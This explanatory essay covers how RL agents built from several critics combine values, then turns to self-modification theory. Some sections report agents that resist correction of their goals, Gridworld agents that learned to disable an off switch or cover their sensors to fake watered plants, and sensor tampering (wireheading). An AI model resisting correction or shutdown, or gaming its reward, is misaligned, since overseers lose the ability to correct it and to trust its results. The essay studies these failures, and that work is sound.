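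*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward can express the task. For example, an owner might want a robot to leave the house by one door and return by the other, but not care which door it uses first. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then either door is optimal for leaving and either is optimal for returning. Leaving and returning by the same door is therefore also optimal, which the owner doesn't want. The problem goes away if the robot's state includes the door it left by.

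A robot can therefore be a single maximizer without having a Markov reward. The differences in discounting, beliefs and arbitration described below are harder to reconcile with a single maximizer.

### Different discount factors

In a constructed example, the robot has two critics for the same food reward, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and averages their values. It can have 1 unit of food at a certain time or 1.25 units one step later. Which it prefers depends on how far away the meals are.

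| Steps until the smaller meal | Value of the smaller meal | Value of the larger meal | Preferred meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.196 | Larger |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.534 | Larger |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.663 | Smaller |
| 0 | 1 | 0.875 | Smaller |

Ten steps ahead, the robot plans to wait for the larger meal, but it takes the smaller one when that arrives, although it has learned nothing new about either. The critic with a discount factor of 0.5 always values the smaller meal more, and the one with 0.9 always ranks the larger first. But ten steps ahead, the first critic discounts a unit of food to 0.001 and the second to 0.349, so the second determines the plan. The first critic regains its influence as the meals get closer, and the robot switches to the smaller meal.

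At any one moment, the robot's preferences satisfy all four axioms. But they violate *dynamic consistency*, which requires the robot's preference today about tomorrow's choice to match its preference tomorrow. The robot is therefore not a unified maximizer, which would have one utility function for all its choices over time.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, deliberately built an agent with many discount factors. It learns separate Q-values for each factor and combines them to approximate hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a positive constant. Hyperbolic discounting fits many measurements of people and animals. It can explain why somebody would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. Fedus and colleagues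 cite a 1955 proof that exponential discounting, which uses one fixed factor per step, is the only form based on delay alone that never produces such reversals.

Pitis gives an example of how much harm a reversal can do. An agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

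| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays once and plans to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. More accurate critics wouldn't help, because today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do tomorrow. At every step it compares 0.5 for playing with 0.3 for working, so it would choose to play even if it correctly predicted that it would play forever.

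The problem is general. Pitis proves that if objectives may have different discount factors, no method of combining them always satisfies the four axioms, dynamic consistency, and Pareto indifference while giving every objective some influence. The proof uses two plans that the work objective values equally and the play objective doesn't. The combined agent's preference between them then comes entirely from play, so it has to weaken with delay at play's discount rate. Swapping the two objectives shows that it also has to weaken at work's rate, which is impossible if the rates differ. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a related result about groups whose members discount the future differently. Any rule that respects the members' unanimous preferences either makes one member a dictator or produces inconsistent choices over time.

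### Weights that remember

Pitis's remedy lets the weights depend on history. After every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor:

$$w_i \leftarrow \gamma_i\,w_i$$

In the work-and-play example, both weights start at 1, so the agent plays, because play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. At the next step the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, which makes play worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works. Work has the higher value at every later step, so the agent carries out the plan that was best at the start. The combined reward is no longer Markov, but the agent has to store only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history.

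Pitis's rule seems less arbitrary if we read a discount factor as the chance of surviving each step to collect later rewards, an interpretation that Fedus and colleagues explain. Suppose the robot with two meals considers survival rates of 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely. Its overall chance of surviving ten steps is 0.175, the average we used in the table. If it does survive them, the probability that the true rate is 0.9 rises to about 99.7%. A robot that updates its beliefs this way waits for the larger meal, as it planned. Its updated probabilities are proportional to the rule's weights. The inconsistent robot returns to equal weights at every step, as though it had learned nothing from surviving.

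If the discount factors represent real differences in the parts' preferences, the remedy has a serious drawback, because after ten steps play's weight is only 0.3% of work's. The agent is consistent because it keeps following its priorities from the first step, even if its designer's priorities change later. The theorem also doesn't determine the combined agent's own discount factor, and Pitis regards choosing one as an ethical question that mathematics alone can't settle.

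As a compromise, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, in which the agent gradually forgets its old weights. In an example where the designer comes to value occasional play over the first ten steps, an agent with full commitment plays once and then works forever. An agent that keeps 90% of its old weights at each step plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays every tenth step. By the standards of the first step, full commitment is worth 3.200, keeping 90% is worth 3.105, and keeping no memory of past weights is worth 2.635.

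*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an agent several critics with different discount factors and a small gating network that weights the critics according to the current state. The network learns to make the weighted sum predict the undiscounted total reward. If it succeeded perfectly, all the critics would serve one consistent objective.

Samiei and colleagues tested the agent in ten runs on three grid tasks in a row, with 4,000 episodes of each. Its return stayed between 36 and 40, close to what the best single discount factor achieved on each task. In the last task, the agent learned in every run to reach a 36-point prize before it disappeared, but it collected the remaining 4 points less reliably. In five runs the gate favoured discount factors that had done worse on their own. The results show that an agent can adapt its horizon without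 manual tuning, but not that its choices are consistent over time.

### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies a machine that two people with different beliefs build to act for both of them.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

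No fixed weights produce the second policy. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her share is higher, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it is lower, Bob does. (At exactly one third or two thirds there are ties, but Critch proves that no way of breaking them gives both people 27.)

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for both people by their own standards. Critch proves that such a policy must maximize, for some starting weights $w_j$,

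$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)\;\mathbb{E}_j[\,U_j \mid o\,]$$

where $o$ is everything the robot has observed so far, $P_j(o)$ is the probability that person $j$ gave to those observations in light of the robot's actions, and $\mathbb{E}_j$ is an average that uses that person's beliefs. The robot judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and its priorities shift towards whoever predicted the observations better. If the weights start equal and an event occurs that Alice gave a probability of 0.8 and Bob 0.2, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After another such event, they are about 0.94 and 0.06.

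In effect, the robot settles a bet in which each person trades influence in situations they consider unlikely for influence in those they consider likely, so both are happy with the deal in advance. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never change and Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

Critch shows that this robot's policy is optimal for one imaginary problem, in which a hidden coin determines both whose beliefs are correct and whose utility counts. The robot can therefore be described as a single maximizer, but its utility function depends on a coin that neither Alice nor Bob believes in. An observer who knew the odds of red and green and assumed that the robot cared only about how much cake each person got could not find a utility function that explained why the colour mattered.

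The bet can also be a bad deal given what the robot believes. Pitis warns that this kind of bargain can be socially worse if the agent carrying it out is better informed than the people it serves. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, Alice and Bob will each get 15 on average from the bet, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. Critch's theorem assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It does not settle whether they would report those beliefs honestly.

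The critics of a single robot usually learn from the same experience, so they should disagree less than Alice and Bob. Local-greedy critics are an exception, because they may agree about everything in the yard and still make incompatible predictions about what the robot will do, as they did when it waited forever between its feeder and its tap. Their sum then isn't the expected utility of anything the robot can do.

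### Arbiters that violate the axioms

Some arbiters can't produce a unified maximizer even if every critic uses the same discount factor and probabilities. Majority voting between pairs of actions can produce a cycle, which violates transitivity. A strict priority for safety over food violates continuity, because no chance of extra food makes up for even a small chance of lower safety. Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in the 1950s and obtained utilities with several dimensions.

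A more common design maximizes one expected reward while keeping another above a threshold. Bowling and colleagues show that this breaks two axioms. In a made-up example set in the yard, a robot maximizes expected food, provided that its expected safety score is not negative. It ranks any option that meets this limit above any option that doesn't.

| Option | Expected food | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
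| A: hedge | 2 | 0 |
| B: road | 6 | −1 |
| C: stay home | 0 | 3 |

The robot prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin will be tossed, and the robot has to stay home on tails. A plan to take the road on heads has an expected food value of 3 and an expected safety score of 1, while a plan to take the hedge on heads has an expected food value of 1 and an expected safety score of 1.5. Both plans meet the limit, so the robot plans to take the road, which has the higher expected food value. This violates independence, because the chance of staying home has reversed the robot's preference between A and B.

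The reversal also makes the robot change its plan. If the coin lands on heads and the robot applies its limit again, the safe alternative no longer counts toward the average, the road breaks the limit, and the robot takes the hedge. A designer could prevent this by making the robot commit to its original plan, as Pitis's weights do for discounting. The designer could also replace the limit with a fixed weight on safety, which turns the rule back into a weighted sum.

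Continuity fails because a small violation counts as much as a large one. A gamble might lead either to the road or to a safe place with 10 units of food and a safety score of 0. With no chance of the road, the gamble is better than the hedge. Any chance of the road pushes the gamble's expected safety below zero and makes it worse than the hedge, so no odds make the two equally good.

### A causal test for the parts

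None of this shows whether the robot's parts have goals of their own. For that we can use the definition proposed in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is exactly the right shape to stop the water, but it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

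The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The mouse's choice of direction counts as a decision because, if an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse starts going left.

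The experimenter finds the mouse's goal by cutting causal links and checking which changes the mouse still responds to. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse still responds to changes in how it gets cheese even when getting cheese affects nothing else, so cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds in the best possible way.

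The result depends on whether we count the process that created a system as part of it. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a trained policy with frozen weights is usually not an agent by this definition, but the policy together with its training process is. The yard robot's critics can therefore pass the test only while they are learning, or if we imagine retraining them in a changed yard.

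Kenton and colleagues also apply the algorithm to a simple actor-critic system that takes a single action. It finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high value from the critic, and the critic's goal is a small squared error between its prediction and the reward. If the experimenter leaves out the internal variables and keeps only actions, states and rewards, the algorithm finds one agent that seeks reward. Both descriptions are correct at their own level of detail. The one-agent description is more useful for predicting what the system will try to influence, since neither part seeks reward directly.

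### Heads, modules and bidders

An accuracy-trained head can therefore count as an agent, but its goal is to predict correctly, not to get more food. We can distinguish it from other kinds of part by imagining two changes and giving each part time to learn after each change. In one, we move the food to another corner of the yard. In the other, we reverse the arbiter, so that a high number from the food part makes the robot less likely to do what that part favours.

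| Part | After the food moves | After the arbiter is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained head | Predicts food in the new corner | Predicts the robot's new behaviour |
| Local-greedy module | Favours the new corner | Doesn't change |
| Bidding module | Favours the new corner | Learns to bid low |

The local-greedy module adapts to changes in the yard but not in the arbiter, because it estimates values as if it were always in control. It has a goal, but it can't work towards it through the other modules. The bidding module adapts to both because it receives more reward when its bids steer the robot towards food. Of the three, it is the most like a separate agent inside the robot. The theories in Nash voting are of the same kind.

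The accuracy-trained head's predictions influence what the robot does and therefore how accurate they turn out to be. Suppose the tap gives 0 or 10 units of water with equal chances and a puddle always gives 4. The correct estimates are 5 and 4, so the robot goes to the tap, and the squared error there is always 25. If the head estimated the tap at 3, the robot would go to the puddle and the error would be 0. A head that did everything possible to reduce its error would therefore underestimate the tap.

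Ordinary temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for the chosen action towards what the robot received, without accounting for how the estimate affects the next choice. But a designer who trained many robots and kept the one with the smallest prediction errors could end up with a head that avoids uncertainty in this way. This is a constructed argument, and Kenton and colleagues didn't test learned networks.

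The algorithm has trouble separating parts that share a goal. In one example, a person and a robot assistant have the same utility function, and the algorithm merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to fix. Inside a single robot, the same result may be what we want, since two bidding modules that each receive the robot's total reward have the same goal.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the criterion of Kenton and colleagues but also requires a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. A module that learned its bids by trial and error might adapt to a reversed arbiter without representing why low bids now work.

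The two tests can disagree in either direction. The robot that averages discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 contains only predictors, but no single utility function over time fits its choices. Although the modules of the bunny on the five-by-five grid have opposing goals, a learned arbiter can make the bunny a single maximizer over the actions those modules propose.

### Does any behaviour fit some utility function?

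A sceptic may object that being a unified maximizer means very little. Whatever the robot does, we can write down a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to all others. Even the robot that plans to wait for a larger meal and then takes the smaller one maximizes such a function.

The objection is correct if we write the utility function afterwards and define it over complete histories. A related problem affects attempts to infer a system's goals from its internal workings. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats systems as if they were solving decision problems under uncertainty. It finds that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as acting on the world.

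The test is informative only if we say in advance what the utility function may depend on, then check whether it predicts new choices. If the function may depend only on how much the robot eats and when, the robot with two discount factors fails, because it ranks the same two meals differently at different times. If the function may also depend on the date of each choice, the robot passes, but we can no longer use its plans to predict what it will do. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom restricts the function much more tightly, and even some sensible goals violate it.

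Changing the robot's environment is a stronger check than watching the robot for longer. The robot that waits forever between its feeder and its tap behaves exactly like one that values standing still most. If we remove the tap and let both robots learn again, the one that values standing still most won't move. The other will walk to the feeder and eat, because its food critic values eating at 1 and waiting at 0.9, and there is no longer any water to wait for.

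## Self-modification judged by the sum of the critics

In the opening example, a robot that added its critics' values kept its water critic, because deleting it would have lowered the water value by more than it raised the food value. This reasoning is a special case of an older argument that an agent with one utility function will usually avoid changing its goals. The argument depends on how the agent predicts and scores its future after an edit, and agents with several critics can do this in different ways.

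### Why a maximizer would keep its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He gives the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript. A change to an agent's software affects everything it does afterwards, so if the change alters its goals, the agent may act badly, judged by its current goals, for the rest of its existence. His example is an agent that loves books and then, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them. An agent that can foresee this will refuse the change.

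For the yard robot, we can write the argument in one line. Suppose the robot already follows the policy $\pi^*$ that is best for the weighted sum of its critics, and an edit would make it follow another policy, $\pi_e$. Then

$$\sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi^*} \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi_e}$$

because the unedited robot could already do anything the edited one would do. Changing its goals can help only if the edit itself brings some benefit, such as a free meal.

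Omohundro's three exceptions fit this pattern. An agent's utility function might refer to the numbers stored inside it, so that changing them achieves the goal. The function might take up storage space that the agent needs. Or the agent might adopt a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and reveal that desire to a rival as a deterrent. In each case, the stored goals matter in some way besides guiding the agent's choices.

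Hibbard (2012) proved the argument as a theorem in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In the model, a policy takes the history so far and outputs an action together with the policy that will make the next choice. The agent picks the pair with the highest expected utility. Switching to a new policy can never be strictly better than keeping the current one. If it were, the new policy would have to do better from some point on, after at least one possible observation, but the current policy by definition picks the best pair after every history.

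The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant and that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program. The second assumption rules out the revenge case, in which a rival reads the agent's new goals. The agent must also change its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy when there is a tie.

Hibbard adds that an agent can't recognize a better model of the world by looking ahead with the model it already has. This limit can also keep an agent from replacing a faulty critic. Suppose the food critic values a visit to the feeder at 6 when it is really worth 2. An accurate critic would send the robot elsewhere, but the current critic would score that as a loss of food, so the robot would refuse the replacement. Ordinary learning still corrects the error, because it compares the critic's estimates with rewards the robot has already received.

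### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when goal preservation fails, using models of two kinds of edit. In *policy modification*, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy that will select its next action. In *utility modification*, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of a policy, and then follows the best policy for that function. In both models, the agent can make any available edit at any time, which is more than a real agent could do.

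The paper defines three agents, which differ in how they value the future after an edit.

| Agent | Judges later outcomes by | Assumes later actions come from | Attitude to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its current or its future policy | Seeks them |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful ones |

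Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent, using utility functions that score every step between 0 and 1. A *hedonistic* agent does best by adopting a utility function that scores everything as 1, which guarantees a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever happens. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 by typing a command. After that, it has no reason to win at chess. Its only goal may be to survive and collect more utility, or it may have no reason even to avoid being switched off.

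An *ignorant* agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in whether they include an edit to itself. It therefore has no reason either to change itself or to avoid an action that wrecks its own software.

For a *realistic* agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. This holds however the agent breaks ties, so it may rewrite its code to run faster as long as it still acts equally well. Hibbard's theorem would hold even for an ignorant agent, because his rule about ties is enough to stop it from editing itself. The guarantee for realistic agents covers only situations the agent can reach, so the agent may adopt a policy that would act badly after a sequence of events that its own choices prevent.

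The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every edit would do, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on which edits it has made. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because they define performance by the same standard that the agent maximizes. For a designer, the practical content is that the agent must foresee how an edit will change its behaviour and must judge the result by its current goals.

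Meeting both conditions causes problems. A realistic agent will resist people who try to correct a badly specified goal. If it learns its goals from people by gradually changing its utility function, it may edit itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because random experiments lower its expected utility.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes one way to address an agent's resistance to goal updates. It treats the agent's goal as part of the state and constructs goals that lead the agent to accept updates sent through designated channels. Its definitions refer to the policy that would be best if those updates never took effect. Roughly, such an agent is designed to plan as if these updates will not change its goal, but it can still predict the effects of other edits realistically.

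### Tripling a weight and deleting a critic

We can apply the three definitions to the robot with a constructed example. The robot gives food and water a weight of 1 each and expects 6 units of each. It could edit itself to triple the weight on food. It would then stay near the feeder and get 10 units of food and no water.

Let $w$ be the current weights, $w'$ the new ones, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi'$ the policy after the edit. The three agents score the edit as

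$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Realistic:}\quad & \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi'} = 10 + 0 = 10 \\
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \sum_i w'_i V_i^{\pi'} = 3 \times 10 + 0 = 30 \\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi} = 6 + 6 = 12
\end{aligned}
$$

Leaving the weights alone scores 12 in every case. The realistic robot therefore refuses the edit, the hedonistic robot accepts it, and the ignorant robot is indifferent.

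The hedonistic comparison is between 30 points on one scale and 12 points on another. Multiplying both weights by ten would raise the hedonistic score from 12 to 120 without changing any of the robot's choices, so a realistic robot would be indifferent to that edit.

Now suppose the edit deletes the water critic instead. The robot would again end up with 10 units of food and no water.

| Edit | Realistic score | Hedonistic score | Ignorant score |
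|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Triple the weight on food | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Delete the water critic | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Here even the hedonistic robot refuses, because deletion removes the 6 points it expected from water. But it would agree to delete a critic that predicts only penalties. Suppose a robot expects 6 from food and −3 from damage, for a total of 3. Without its damage critic, it would take a dangerous route worth 10 for food and −20 for damage. A realistic robot counts that damage, scores the deletion at −10 and refuses, while a hedonistic robot ignores it, scores the deletion at 10 and accepts. Designers often express safety as a penalty, and a hedonistic agent has the most to gain from deleting that kind of critic.

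These scores also assume that each critic correctly values what the robot will do after the edit. Shared-policy critics can do this if they have learned from what the robot does without its water critic. Deleting the water critic raises the food critic's score by 4 and lowers the water critic's by 6, so the sum falls by 2.

With local-greedy critics, the sum may stay the same when the robot deletes its water critic. Suppose the robot could get 10 units of food by pursuing only food, or 10 of water by pursuing only water. The food critic's prediction is based on the assumption that it will choose every later action, so it predicts 10 whether or not the water critic exists. The water critic also predicts 10, because deleting it wouldn't change how much water the robot could collect by pursuing only water. The sum is 20 either way. The assumption that makes these critics overestimate the total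 also hides the effect of the deletion, so their sum is "ignorant" in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

If deleting the water critic came with 1 unit of food, the local-greedy total would rise from 20 to 21 and the robot would delete the critic. Shared-policy critics would value the same offer at 11 and refusing it at 12, so the robot would refuse. It would accept more than 2 units of food, because it would then be better off by its current weights. These results are derived from the definitions, not from an experiment.

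### Four things an agent could edit

Besides the weights and critics, a robot might change the source of its rewards or the actor that picks its actions. Continued learning affects each kind of edit differently.

| Target | Example of an edit | Effect of continued learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Triple the weight on food | Leaves the weight alone and fits the critics to the new behaviour |
| Critic | Raise the value of the feeder from 6 to 60 | Moves the estimate back towards 6 |
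| Reward source | Make the food sensor report 1 at every step | Teaches the critics to expect the false readings |
| Actor | Always walk to the tap | Pushes the actor back towards actions the critics value |

Editing a critic to overestimate the feeder's value makes the robot go there more often, but each visit moves the estimate back toward the true value. With a step size of 0.5 and a true value of 6, an estimate of 60 falls to 33 after one visit, 19.5 after two, and 6.05 after ten.

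Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove a general result that explains this. If a critic stores its values in a table, its estimates converge to the same values wherever they start. Those values depend on the rewards, the environment, the discount factor and the rule for choosing the next action in the update. The proof requires that such a set of values exists, that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. An edit only gives the critic a new starting point, so to change its values permanently the robot would also have to change something else, most obviously the source of its rewards.

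An edit that lowers an estimate can last longer. If the robot sets the value of the feeder to −60 and never explores, it won't go there again, so it won't find out that the number is wrong. The robot could also preserve an edit by switching off its learning rule. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides an agent differently for this reason, counting the update rule and the rule for accepting edits as separate targets alongside memory, reward and what the agent can represent.

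Deleting a critic is more like changing a weight than editing an estimate. Deleting the water critic or setting its weight to zero stops water from affecting the sum. But a critic with zero weight keeps learning, so the owner can restore its weight later, whereas a deleted critic has to relearn its values from scratch.

The sum of the critics gives much less protection against tampering with the reward source. The critics predict the reward sensors' readings, not how much the robot will eat. With a discount factor of 0.9, a food sensor stuck at 1 is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The robot could then spend all its time at the tap and collect 10 units of water as well. Its current critics and weights score the tampering at 20, compared with 12 for leaving the sensor alone, so it breaks the sensor even though it would not triple the weight on food.

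Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and treat it separately from self-modification. Under their theorem, a realistic chess program would not change its utility function, but it could still alter the chessboard software to make it report a win. Omohundro's solution is to define utility by events in the world instead of a number in a register.

Hibbard worked this out for an agent that calculates utility from a learned model of its environment. In one of his two examples, the agent has to predict the next value of an observed variable and can also overwrite its own observations. It scores 0.875 on average if it leaves them unaltered but 0.5 if it overwrites them, because it then has to guess, so it leaves them alone. This isn't a general proof, and the agent leaves its observations alone because it still needs the information. Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable environment,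 an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything.

Trained agents do tamper with their observations when this increases their reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated garden where an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the plants look watered. A2C, a standard actor-critic agent, and Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, both learned to use the bucket.

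### Edits the robot has never tried

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do. A *model-free* agent, which learns values by trial and error without a model of its environment, does not know this at the start. Before the yard robot first deletes its water critic, its estimates of that action's value are either the critics' initial values or a neural network's extrapolations from other actions. The robot might delete the critic because an untrained estimate was high, or keep it because the estimate was low, without having judged the consequences in either case.

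Trying the edit may not help either. Once the water critic is gone, the robot has no component that can learn how much water it is losing. The food critic carries on and records more food. From the robot's own experience, the deletion would look like a success. It could learn the true cost only if somebody restored the critic after each trial, or kept it running as a passive predictor while the food critic was in charge. (This argument is also a derivation, and it applies to any edit that removes the part needed to evaluate it.)

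A robot with a good model could simulate what would happen after the deletion and apply both critics to the result before deciding. Most theoretical work on self-modification assumes that the agent can do something like this. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers had "mostly left untouched" the case in which an agent modifies itself through actions whose consequences it doesn't yet know.

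### Whisky and gold

Leike and colleagues designed a test for this case. The agent crosses a grid to reach a gold coin, which gives 50 points and ends the episode. It loses 1 point with every step. It can gain 5 points by walking over a flask of whisky, but drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then acts at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent's input includes whether it has drunk the whisky, so it can learn separate values for the two conditions. It can also learn from its mistakes, because it starts each episode sober.

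The Rainbow agent trained for a million steps with its usual Q-learning update and again with a Sarsa update. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, while the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. The test didn't apply to A2C, which has no exploration rate for the whisky to change.

Q-learning's estimates assume the best next action, so they value the drunk state as though the agent would walk straight to the gold, and drinking seems to add 5 points while losing few. Sarsa's estimates include the delay because they use the agent's actual next action, which is usually random when it is drunk. The result also depends on how many steps of actual rewards each update uses. In these runs, Rainbow's updates used one step plus an estimate of later rewards. Leike and colleagues report that with three steps instead, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky.

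Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to off-policy versus on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation was incomplete. They ran four algorithms on a smaller version of the test, in which drunken moves tended to lead away from the gold. They also used the off-switch test from the same suite, in which a supervisor may stop the agent in a corridor unless the agent first detours to press a button that disables the switch.

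| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the intended policy | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the agent really takes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | None, since it scores whole episodes | No | Yes |

Both kinds of Sarsa are on-policy, but only Empirical Sarsa avoids the whisky, because its learning takes account of the difference between what the agent intended and what it did. The same property determines what happens in the off-switch test. The algorithms that avoid damaging themselves with whisky also disable the switch, and the others do neither, so none of them behaves well in both tests. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can fix this by choosing which interventions the algorithm treats as part of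 the environment, though this works only for simple kinds of intervention.

Langlois and Everitt's analysis also applies to separate critics. For the food critic, the arbiter is an outside influence that sometimes replaces the action the critic values most. They prove that Q-learning ignores these replacements if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A local-greedy food critic is a Q-learner for food, so the arbiter's choices don't affect the values the critic ends up with.

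Some shared-policy critics have a similar flaw. If they update towards the action with the highest sum, they match a single Q-learner for the total reward, which drinks the whisky. After the robot deletes its water critic, their estimates would also still be based on a robot that weighs food against water. To predict the effect of an edit, their updates have to use the actions that the edited robot takes.

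*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes the test among five gridworlds for agents that read a text description of their environment. The description calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention random actions or self-modification, so an agent has to discover the danger through experience.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In a more recent experiment, *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models a tool for rewriting their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Across 54 runs, Stroganov told the models to make themselves happier, to make themselves better, or to do whatever they liked.

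The choice of model affected when editing stopped more than the instructions did. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared that they had finished in every run, whereas GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in the prompts of all six models, even after many rounds of editing.

This is weak evidence of goal preservation, because Stroganov measured the values expressed in the prompts, not how the models behaved. The underlying network that wrote and judged every draft also never changed, so the stability may come from its training, which the models could not edit.

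In another experiment, self-improving coding agents did change the values they started with. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave agents written values, such as openness or conservation, and let some of them revise these values every round. The gap between the best and worst average scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed as when agents could revise them. With revision, agents that started with openness did worse than with fixed values, and those that started with conservation did better. In a preliminary reading, the revised values were longer and more specific to the task.

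An agent whose final goal was conservation should have protected that goal. These agents seem to have treated their written values more like working instructions, which they could rewrite to suit the task. If so, the result doesn't contradict the argument for goal preservation, because an agent can change its instructions while keeping the goal they serve. A better test would give an agent control over the weights of its own critics and enough experience to predict the effects of each change.

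## Self-modification when critics hold vetoes or take turns

A robot that adds its critics' values would give up its water critic for enough food, which in the earlier example was anything above 2 units. If each critic can veto edits, no amount of food is enough, because the water critic's value would still fall from 6 to 0. If the critics take turns, the result depends on which one is in control when the offer comes.

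Vetoes therefore seem to protect every critic, but only if the critics foresee the loss, so a local-greedy water critic wouldn't object to its own deletion. Vetoes also block actions that would benefit both critics in the long run, so the critics may have a reason to give up their vetoes.

### Preferences with gaps

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a person who prefers pepperoni or mushrooms on a pizza to plain cheese, and likes both together best. Offered a swap between pepperoni and mushrooms, this person keeps whichever pizza they already have. Their preferences are incomplete because they neither rank the two pizzas nor regard them as equally good. If they were indifferent, they would swap for a tiny bonus.

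The pizza eater seems to be a counterexample to a common argument that an agent must act like a maximizer of expected utility or else waste resources. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out a version of this argument, which predicts that advanced AI systems will behave like such maximizers. The pizza eater's preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can charge them for swaps that lead back to where they started, yet no utility function over toppings describes those preferences.

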